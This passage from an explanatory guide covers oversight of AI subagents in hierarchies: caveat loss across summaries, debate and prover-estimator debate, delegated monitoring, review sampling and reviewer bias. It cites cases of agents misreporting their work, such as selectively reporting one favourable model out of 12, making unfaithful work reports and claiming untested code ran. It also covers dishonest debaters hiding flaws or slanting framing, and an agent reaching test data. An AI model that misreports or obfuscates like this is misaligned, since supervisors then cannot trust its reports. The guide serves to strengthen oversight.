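The subagent should also copy the exact figures and quotations behind its main claim, since paraphrasing can change them. If space is short, it should first cut background, the account of its efforts and explanations of standard methods.

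A layered report puts this information where a busy supervisor will see it. For the tutoring programme, the layers might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Size | When the supervisor reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Unsettled. One of 12 models gave 6 points (p = 0.03), but the planned model gave 1 point (p = 0.61). I did not open an evaluation that found no measurable difference." | About 50 tokens | Always |
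| Fixed fields | Attempts, coverage, sources, changes of plan and doubts, with log entry numbers | About 1,450 tokens | Before using the answer |
| Stored trace | Entries 1 to 33, with the code, saved pages and written reasoning | 60,000 tokens | In excerpts, or in full by a separate reviewer |

The headline has to include the most serious qualification, because an orchestrator may pass on nothing else. In the simulated job-programme trials, an orchestrator that passed on only the headline would usually have lost the corrected p-value. A link can't make up for a qualification missing from the headline. If the headline were still "Yes, by about 6 points", the orchestrator would have no reason to open entry 22, where the planned model gave 1 point.

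The trace also has to last as long as anyone might rely on the answer. Claude Code keeps traces for 30 days by default, so if a school board reads a briefing two months after it was written, the links to the trace will no longer work. The harness should save the trace entries behind each main claim alongside the briefing.

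## Passing reports through several levels of supervision

A layered report works when its reader can open the trace beneath the headline, but in a larger system several summaries may separate the reader from the trace. Suppose the schools briefing grows so much that the orchestrator appoints a lead agent for tutoring, with subagents of its own. The lead agent summarises its subagents' reports for the orchestrator. The orchestrator then summarises several lead agents' reports for an official, who writes a paragraph for the school board.

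If each level keeps a caveat with probability 0.9, independently of the other levels, the caveat survives n levels with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three levels and 59% for five. If a report has five independent caveats, all five would survive three levels only 21% of the time. For a single caveat to have a 95% chance of surviving three levels, each level would have to keep it 98.3% of the time.

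### How quickly caveats disappear

The figure of 0.9 may be too high. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next agent. Of the article's 26 details, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. If they kept disappearing at that rate, only one in eight would survive three levels.

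The wording also became a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The researchers wrote ten texts that gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners in wording that ranged from "speculative" to "biological certainty", and scored each text from 0 to 10 for how assertive it sounded. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten scored about 4.4. In another test, a text presented three views on data privacy, and on average fewer than one of the three remained at the end.

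Most hierarchies have only a few levels, so the early losses matter most. The instruction was also vague, and a brief that explicitly asks for caveats should work better.

### When a lead agent drops a correct finding

A subagent can report a caveat clearly and still have no effect on the final answer. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), three agents sent their work on a data system to a fourth. One included a rule that the system must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The fourth agent's plan covered servers and processing targets but omitted the rule. In another case, an agent labelled a rule about approved software sources a "Critical Security Constraint", but the agent that combined the reports left it out. Both examples used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly small model.

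A summary can also keep all the facts but omit how they are related. *IterSynth* (2026) describes search agents whose running summary correctly recorded two people or things but not the relationship between them. Their final answer was then wrong, although their searches had found all the information needed to answer correctly.

Improving the subagents can help less than improving the lead agent that summarizes their findings. Suppose a lead agent combines three findings, each of which is correct 95% of the time, and its summary is accurate 80% of the time. The orchestrator then receives an accurate summary of three correct findings about 69% of the time (0.95³ × 0.8). Perfect subagents would raise that to 80%, while a perfect lead agent would raise it to about 86%.

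Hirsch and colleagues found that agents later in the flow of information did better in one respect: they invented less than earlier ones. In MS-Agent, none of the orchestrator's mistakes were inventions, compared with 92% of the researcher agent's. But they compared each agent's output with its own inputs, so they wouldn't have counted it as a mistake if the orchestrator faithfully repeated a mistaken note.

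Errors can also spread through a system before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the original error and the first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and several specialised agents, the agents left evidence against the error unused in 90% of the failed runs.

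### Summaries written from other summaries

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the loss caused by summarising once from the loss caused by summarising repeatedly. The experiment used 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough to state all the rules.

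All six models did worse in the chain. After eight agents, most chains had reached the level of a single agent after about four games. Liu then changed what the note's writer could see and what the next agent received. For GPT-6.1-Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most, the average scores in the last four rounds were:

| What the next agent receives | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
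| A note of the same length based on the full record of earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the same agent continues | 4.24 |

Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1-Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. Replacing the agent made no clear difference if the replacement received the full record.

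Instructions to the writer hardly helped. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 1.57 when asked to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Allowing it 1,500 characters raised its score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations. Structuring a report may therefore not be enough. A field for doubts can prompt a subagent to mention a doubt it already has, but it can't reveal a pattern that only becomes visible across several runs.

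GPT-6.1-Sol's notes carried a correct fact forward 89% of the time but supplied a missing one only 14% of the time. A lead agent is in a similar position when it summarises summaries. If it reads only reports, however, it has no chance to rediscover what they left out, whereas each of Liu's agents could do so while playing the game. The size of the loss may also differ in a reporting hierarchy, because these were small artificial games played in sequence.

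### Judging one level at a time

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker or busier supervisor judge work it could not check in full. Researchers proposed several of the best-known methods in 2018 and designed them mainly to produce a reward for training. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea these methods share as using AI to amplify human judgment.

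Iterated amplification splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. Subagents have to pass only their answers to the level above. For example, if the question is whether tutoring works, a subagent might fit 12 statistical models and report only that the best one shows a 6-point gain. Whoever combines the answers would not learn about the other 11 models unless another subquestion was about them.

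Recursive reward modelling trains helper models to assist a person in evaluating a more capable model. The person relies on the helpers' evaluations, and so depends on what the helpers looked for. A helper that checks whether a statistical model is sound would approve the tutoring result, while a helper that looks for selection could catch the problem if it had the log.

OpenAI tried a hierarchy of this sort in 2021, when it trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Human labellers could compare each summary with the passage or summaries it was based on, without reading the book. But if a passage summary left out a murder, a labeller at the next level wouldn't know about it and could approve a chapter summary that failed to explain the plot.

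*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) formalises the problem of outputs that are too large for people to judge. In their model, a high-level policy sets goals, a low-level policy carries them out, and people can rate only outputs below a certain size. If people give numerical scores, rating the small pieces can be enough for the system's average shortfall from the best policy to shrink towards zero as it learns. If they can only say which of two outputs is better, the system needs comparisons at both levels.

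When work is delegated, somebody also has to judge both the 12 tutoring models and how the subagent chose among them.

Judging pieces separately can also fail in practice. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

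### Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

In debate, one AI defends an answer and a second AI attacks it, so the supervisor doesn't have to find the answer's weak point. The two AIs keep narrowing the dispute until a person can settle it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large code change. The attacker claims that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces through the function, and the attacker challenges a single step that uses a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the live system runs a different version. Only the disputed claim and the evidence about it go up to the judge, who then only has to check which version the live system runs.

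An opponent helps because a lone adviser can hide evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters. Human advisers often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. A subagent that reports to an orchestrator is in much the same position as the lone adviser.

But debate has a serious weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the tutoring programme will save the city money:

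1. The debater splits the argument into 100 estimates, such as future wages, staff turnover and inflation.
2. At least one estimate is badly wrong, but all 100 look plausible and each would take weeks to check.
3. The opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the bad estimate. If only one is wrong, a random guess has a 1% chance of hitting it.
4. The opponent challenges an estimate that turns out to be sound, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

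The judge can't solve this by siding with the opponent whenever it claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about an honest argument, and the two debates would look alike. Questioning the dishonest debater may not help, since it may not know where the flaw is either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem arose unplanned in experiments reported in 2020.

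One earlier solution was to make the debater write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. This keeps the debater from hiding errors, but it requires the debater to document every part of the work, including parts nobody would have disputed.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the version of debate designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent estimates probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and he wins.

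If the conclusion requires all 100 estimates to be right, Bob can give each one a probability of 99% without any of those figures looking unfair. But if the estimates are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice has to show that Bob is wrong about a particular estimate, and she can't reliably do that if she doesn't know where the problem is.

The researchers prove that an honest prover can always win if she can split her claim into solvable parts in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computing effort comparable to the prover's, even if her argument isn't stable.

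An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. The chain of 100 estimates is unstable. Raising the probability of each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise that of the conclusion from 37% to 90%, and few people could say whether a forecast of staff turnover is 99% or 99.9% likely to be right. If a conclusion instead needs only three of five independent studies to be right, lowering the probability for each study from 90% to 88% lowers that of the conclusion only from 99.1% to 98.6%.

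The main limitation is that some true claims have no stable argument the prover could find efficiently. An honest prover will then lose, because the judge can't distinguish her argument from a dishonest one. A supervisor using this method would reject some correct findings to avoid accepting false ones.

The evidence is a mathematical proof that assumes ideal debaters, and real models may not argue as well. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors fixed by changing the definition of stability.

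### Checking an answer without seeing the whole process

Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions one AI instead of watching two of them argue. They identify conditions under which the person can safely accept a claim without knowing how the AI reached it:

- The claim has a definite answer and stays the same throughout.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies.
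- There is a known limit on how often the person makes mistakes.
- The person decides in advance how many checks the claim must pass, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out.

Suppose each check has at least a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the reviewer misjudges 2% of checks at random. A false claim will pass five checks at most about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and a true claim will pass all five about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With ten checks, the reviewer would accept at most about 0.1% of false claims, but only 82% of true ones.

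The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If a schedule with J requirements has a conflict, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it. For the tutoring programme, suppose one of the 40 search results would overturn the answer. A random check would find it 2.5% of the time, and it would take 119 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%, so reading all 40 would be quicker. Random checks work best when errors are widespread, or when the reviewer has a test that is likely to expose an error anywhere in the work.

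The study's simulations used a second language model as the reviewer and involved no people. Answers that the reviewer accepted without asking for changes were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Monitoring an agent through another agent

In a hierarchy, the top agent may be unable to question the worker. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider an agent A that delegates a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A may have no agreement with C, and B may not want to reveal who C is. They propose that B should monitor C, then write and cryptographically sign a summary of C's performance. A then checks how well B can monitor C, relying on a trusted third party to certify B's methods.

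A signature shows who wrote the summary and that nobody has changed it since, but not that B looked carefully. The paper's sample summary gives a completion status, a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A similar summary for the tutoring subagent could have a valid signature and a high score without mentioning the 12 models.

A certificate also describes B's methods in general. A can test B more directly by sending it some runs with known faults, such as a hidden choice among 12 models, and counting how many B finds. If B finds eight of ten, A has a rough idea of how far to trust it, although ten faults are too few for a precise estimate. A should also open a few of C's traces and compare them with B's summaries.

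Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring outcomes from monitoring the process, and recommend monitoring the process for long or critical tasks. They also suggest that an agent should split a task into smaller parts until somebody can verify each result precisely, and only then delegate the parts. This works for code with good tests, but less well for the tutoring question, where each of the 12 models passes its own check. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

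Instructions can also change as agents delegate work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this "scope distortion", where an agent omits, changes or broadens a restriction when it delegates further. For example, if the orchestrator tells the lead agent to include all schools but the lead agent leaves this out of its brief to the subagent, the subagent may exclude small schools without breaking any instruction it received. The lead agent's report to the orchestrator should therefore include the brief it gave the subagent.

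### Tiered oversight in healthcare

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) tested a hierarchy of agents modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. A router assigns each medical case to agents in up to three tiers. Each agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and a flag for whether to escalate the case. A single flag is enough to request escalation. The next tier may refuse and send the case back with feedback.

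The agent that makes the final decision receives every individual opinion, each tier's consensus, and summaries of the discussions. A nurse agent's disagreement can therefore reach the deciding agent even if the rest of the nurse agent's tier outvotes it.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored higher than the best alternative on these four benchmarks:

| Test | Tiered system | Best alternative |
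|---|---|---|
| Ethical decisions in medical triage | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Appropriate answers to difficult medical prompts | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Safety questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Resistance to misleading images | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The last two gains are smaller than the reported margins of error. On a fifth benchmark, the paper describes lower scores as safer but treats the highest score as the best, so the result is hard to interpret.

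The hierarchy corrected up to 24% of individual agents' errors. In a separate study, feedback from a doctor acting as the top tier raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. Removing the first tier did the most harm. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, while putting them in the last tier was less safe. This fits the earlier finding by He and colleagues that a better summariser helped more than a better reader.

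The tests measured the safety of answers, so they don't show whether the hierarchy would detect a badly conducted investigation. Escalation usually depends on a lower-tier agent noticing a problem, and the tutoring subagent noticed none. The paper also warns that agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Which proposals would expose the 12 models?

Most of these methods test whether the final claim is true. If the tutoring programme does add 6 points, a perfect debate about that claim would reach the right verdict, and the supervisor might never learn that the subagent had chosen its model from 12 candidates.

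| Proposal | What the supervisor judges | What it would take to expose the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Combined answers to subquestions | A subquestion about how many models the subagent fitted |
| Recursive reward modelling | Work, with helpers' evaluations | A helper that has the log and looks for selection |
| Feedback at two levels | Outputs small enough to rate | A rating of the choice as well as of each model |
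| Debate, including the prover-estimator version | A disputed subclaim | An opponent with the log, and a debate about the strength of the evidence |
| Random checks | Replies to specific challenges | A check that compares the report with the full list of attempts |
| Delegated monitoring | A signed report on another agent | A required field for attempts, and tests of the monitor |
| Tiered oversight | Opinions and escalation flags | An agent in a lower tier that sees the attempts and raises a flag |

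Delegated monitoring comes closest to addressing process-induced errors directly, provided B monitors C's process and reports what it finds. Tiered oversight helps preserve an objection once somebody has raised it. An orchestrator could adapt the other methods by changing the claim, for example by asking two agents to debate "The log supports a confident yes" instead of "The programme works". The opponent would then win by pointing to the planned model, which gave 1 point.

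A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave a supervisor with a distorted picture. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, a debater with a hidden aim can slant each round slightly without much risk of losing, and the effect builds up as the debate continues. A debater without a hidden aim can also present evidence selectively. It might cite three accurate articles simply because they are persuasive, and nobody would mention the press release they were all based on unless the opponent had traced it.

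### Rules for relaying a report

The simplest way to stop losses from multiplying is to send the important items upward unchanged. Each level can write its own summary, but the harness should attach the original caveats and evidence references in a separate list. For the tutoring programme, the list might reach the official like this:

| ID | Caveat, in the subagent's words | Log entry | Status |
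|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | "I fitted 12 models. The planned one gave 1 point." | 22 | Open |
| T2 | "I did not open an evaluation that found no measurable difference." | 1 | Closed by the lead agent, which opened it (entry 41): it covered a different age group |
| T3 | "One dataset did not load." | 8 | Open |

Identifiers make omissions easy to detect. *AgentCollabBench* gave each constraint a unique code and searched for it in the combined report. A harness can do the same at every level and return any report that is missing a code. It should also compare the wording with the original, because an agent could keep a code such as "T1" but soften the sentence beside it.

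A supervisor at any level may close a caveat only by linking to new evidence, as in T2. Supervisors may rank caveats or group similar ones, since eight subagents with three caveats each would otherwise send 24 to the top. The official could see the three most serious in full, with a count of the others and a link to them. But no supervisor should delete a caveat because it seems minor, since its importance may become clear only later, for example when another lead agent reports the same failed dataset.

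Reports should also preserve dissent. If two subagents say the programme works and one says the evidence is too weak, the lead agent should give both positions, with the reasons and sources for each, rather than reduce them to "probably works". *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) has a useful convention for this. Each part of a task returns a summary, references to the evidence and a label of resolved or unresolved, plus a list of gaps if it runs out of time. When a higher level rejects a request to escalate, it should include the refusal and its reasons in the report it passes up.

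Each level should pass on a finding with the subagent's confidence in its original form. If a subagent reports 55% and the lead agent estimates 80%, the lead agent should report both figures and its reason for the change. Wording such as "fairly likely" makes it too easy for the next level to leave out the uncertainty.

Each level should also write its summary from the original reports and, for the main findings, from the relevant parts of the trace. Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. A separate agent can do the extra reading. If nobody can keep the record, a longer summary is the next best option.

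A supervisor at any level should be able to open the original record without permission from the level below. For example, the interface in *DiLLS* (2026) lets a developer start from a summary of each activity and go down to the full log of a single operation. The harness should add new summaries beside the old ones and never overwrite the record. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that nobody can restore material lost in a rewrite if the original observation no longer exists. Where privacy rules prevent the official from reading pupils' data, the harness can hide the names and scores but should still show that the subagent fitted 12 models.

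## Reviewing a report step by step

Even if every caveat reaches the top of a hierarchy, somebody still has to act on it. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. So about 63% of all failed runs contained evidence that no agent acted on.

Agents that do check may check the wrong thing. In 44 of the failed runs, a verifying agent approved something it should have rejected. Sixteen of those runs began with a fabrication, which the verifier could have caught by asking where a fact came from. Two began with a defective brief, so the verifier would have had to ask whether this was the task the user wanted. A general instruction to look for mistakes may prompt neither question, so it helps to give the reviewer a fixed series of steps, with the cheapest first:

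| Step | What to check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Every field has an entry, every link works and the log has no gaps | Software |
| 2. Claims | Each claim matches the log, for the version delivered | Software, then a model |
| 3. Missing work | Searches, attempts and opposing evidence that should be there | A model with the brief and the log, or a human expert |
| 4. Evidence | Whether a sample of passages and outputs supports the claims | A model, with a human for the main claims |
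| 5. Replay | Whether the result depends on order or selection | Software, if a supervisor decides it is worth the cost |
| 6. Decision | Accept, return or escalate | The orchestrator, or a human if the stakes are high |

The subagent shouldn't review its own report. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated agents allocating scarce resources. Agents that audited their own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy they were checking. A reviewer that almost never objects is of little use, even if some of the separate auditors' flags were wrong.

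### Completeness, claims and missing work

Software can do the first step in seconds. It should accept "none" as an answer but return any report that has blanks before anyone spends time reading it.

The reviewer needs the log for the second step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a reader could reconstruct only about a fifth of an agent's actions from its report. The reviewer should also check which version of the work the evidence concerns. In *AgentSWE*, six reports on newly built agents contained claims that the records contradicted, and four of those reports contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Software can catch this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the delivered file with those of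 the tested versions. An automatic claim checker can then compare the remaining claims with the log.

Missing work is harder to find, because the reviewer has to know what should have been there. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to supervise a web-browsing agent. One task was to list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. Because the error was an omitted step, every action in the trace could look sensible.

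Before reading the report, a reviewer can read only the brief and list what a sound investigation would include. For the tutoring programme, the list might include the education ministry's evaluations, a comparison across all schools and at least one search for evidence that the programme failed. The reviewer then compares the list with the coverage and attempt records.

### How many claims to check

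If a share f of the claims is bad and the reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad claim is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of the claims are bad, a reviewer who checks ten claims has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one bad one. A 90% chance requires 22 checks.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use the same calculation for a different kind of audit, in which AI researchers explain AI-written work to an independent examiner. It gives these sample sizes:

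| Share that is bad | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes a large number of claims. If a report has only 40 claims and 4 are bad, ten checks have a 70% chance of finding at least one bad claim, because the reviewer never checks the same claim twice.

It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad claim. A reviewer who notices only half of them needs 45 checks instead of 22, the same number as if 5% of the claims were bad. Even if ten random checks find nothing wrong, the share of bad claims could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

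Claims from the same source tend to be wrong together, so checking ten sentences from one article may reveal little more than checking one. The reviewer should therefore spread the sample across sources. Since a random sample can easily miss a single important claim, the reviewer should check every claim that the answer depends on and sample only the rest.

The same arithmetic works for whole reports. If 37% of reports are unfaithful, as in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, closely checking five random reports would find at least one unfaithful report about 90% of the time. Missing an unfaithful claim can create work later. In the same study, dealing with one after a user challenged it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

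### When to sample by risk

Random sampling becomes impractical when errors are rare. If 1% of claims contain errors, a reviewer must check 230 to have a 90% chance of finding one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend using signs of risk to choose what to check when failure rates are low, while still choosing some of the sample at random. In a subagent's report, such signs include a confident claim of completion, a change of plan after seeing results, and a conclusion that depends on a single source.

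The riskiest claim isn't always the best one to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers for human review by:

review value = chance of being wrong × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

Suppose the schools briefing contains a figure that has a 40% chance of being miscopied and a claim that has a 70% chance of being too broad. The researchers give wrong numbers a score of 1 for ease of correction and 1 for impact, and they give overly broad claims 0.09 for ease of correction and 2 for impact. If both take equally long to check, their review values are 0.40 × 1 × 1 = 0.40 for the figure and 0.70 × 0.09 × 2 ≈ 0.13 for the claim. The reviewer checks the figure first because it can be corrected directly from the source.

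Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, close to the minimum possible. But ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that the reviewer could correct from the available evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102. As a result, 88% of the wrong answers stayed uncorrected with risk ranking and 72% with review-value ranking.

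This ranking has a serious drawback for process-induced errors because it left every overly broad claim unreviewed, and the tutoring subagent's "yes" is an error of that kind. The test gave credit only for corrections, but a supervisor can also withhold a claim or send it back. The researchers also created the errors and chose the scores for ease and impact themselves. So the ranking suits routine factual claims, but a supervisor should put the main conclusion and any change of plan in a separate queue that always gets reviewed.

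Any rule for choosing what to review can miss a whole category. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tested a method for deciding which parts of an AI assessment a human should also judge. The method never selected ethics and societal impact, because fewer than 4% of the reviews in its data discussed the subject. The paper recommends fully reviewing some randomly chosen cases and recording what no human has checked.

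That record matters most when reviewers are busy. In the resource-allocation simulation, a heavier load sharply reduced the share of cases the auditor reached, but hardly changed how well it judged the cases it saw. Putting risky cases first recovered some of the loss. Without a count of unreviewed cases, a supervisor could have mistaken a drop in problems found for a drop in actual problems.

To estimate how often a subagent is wrong, for example when deciding whether to keep using it, a supervisor needs a different sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sorted GPT-5.5's answers to a question-answering benchmark into groups by the model's confidence. With 200 human checks, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, compared with 4.6 points when taking equal numbers from every group.

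Sometimes no choice of sample is good enough. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calculates the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a quality target:

share to review = (target − a) ÷ ((1 − a) × c)

Here a is the agent's accuracy before review, and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. If a is 55%, c is 65% and the target is 80%, the reviewer has to check 0.25 ÷ 0.2925, or about 85% of the outputs. For a target of 90%, the formula gives 120%, so even checking every output would not be enough, and the orchestrator would need a more accurate subagent or a reviewer that corrects more errors.

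Azevedo also warns about masking, where corrections hide how poor the original work was. An agent that is right 67% of the time will appear to be right 90% of the time if a reviewer fixes 70% of its errors. So the harness should record the error rate before corrections, and the orchestrator should use that figure when deciding how much to trust the subagent next time. These results come from theory and simulations.

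### Replay, return and escalation

If an answer is important enough, the harness can replay the run with the evidence in a different order, as Xiao and Yu did, or test the choice of analysis on subsamples, as in *Inference after coding agents*. The supervisor then makes one of three decisions:

- Accept the report if its main claims hold and its headline includes the remaining serious doubts.
- Return it if the subagent can supply a specific missing record or check.
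- Escalate it if the records conflict, the subagent has taken an irreversible action without approval, or a second return has failed to fix the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues use similar grades of pass, conditional pass and failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. Audits that could not take place get a separate grade, which has the same consequences as a failure until the audit happens. A supervisor could likewise treat a report with a missing log as unverified, instead of assuming the work was done properly.

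When a supervisor returns a report, it should name the missing item without mentioning the result it hopes for. For example, it could write "Run the planned model on the second dataset" rather than "See if you can find a clearer effect," which would start another round of selection.

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-handled return. The research system saves a checkpoint after every action, and separate audit agents can query the full record. One audit found that the system had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The researchers located the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap in the sandbox and reran the affected work.

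### How reviewers go wrong

A convincing explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an AI. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | People who agreed when the AI was right | People who agreed when the AI was wrong |
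|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed more with wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, but adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that 10-point drop.

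People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself, agreeing with 70% of these answers compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. In one explanation, the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil was followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the questions may have differed in difficulty.

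Providing sources helps only to a limited extent. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who opened one may already have been more careful. The sources in the experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which supervisors can't assume about a subagent's sources.

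A sensible-looking process can mislead people in the same way. In research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had taken a "reasonable" approach. The researchers compared three ways to summarise a run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. The researchers then built an interface that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the exact effects are uncertain.

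More time and advice may not help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, a study presented at the AI conference AAAI, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 people to judge the answers that GPT-4, an older model, gave to 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial view, saw the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written.

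The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contradicting information as confirmation. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions for the model's wrong answers would help a non-expert find the right answer.

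Experts can be swayed by an AI's answer too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists who saw an AI's estimate ended up, on average, about halfway between their own first estimate and the AI's. Time pressure made the effect stronger.

AI assistance sometimes improves human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking legal cases against a set of requirements did better with an AI assistant. They caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the mistakes they accepted.

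The kind of help also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Giving people smaller subtasks, without the AI's answers, avoided this imbalance. But when the AI was right, people given subtasks were 25 points less accurate than those who saw its answers.

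Queen and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Audit agents with the full record of a research project detected errors planted by the researchers with an F1 score of 96.5%. Findings from people who could question an audit agent matched planted errors nine times as often as findings from people who had only the paper and the code. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agent from that of the fuller record, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, these reviewers could ask where a number came from and get an answer from the record, while Recchia's participants had to search the web, often without finding an answer.

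Model reviewers have weaknesses too. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that most of the models tested as judges often changed their decision when the same evidence came in a different order.

### What the reviewer should see first

An orchestrator that only wants to use a finding should read the headline first. A reviewer should see it late, because the answer and a fluent explanation can shape how they read everything else. A better order is:

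1. the brief, from which the reviewer lists the work to expect;
2. the harness's counts, the original plan and its result, and any mismatches with the log;
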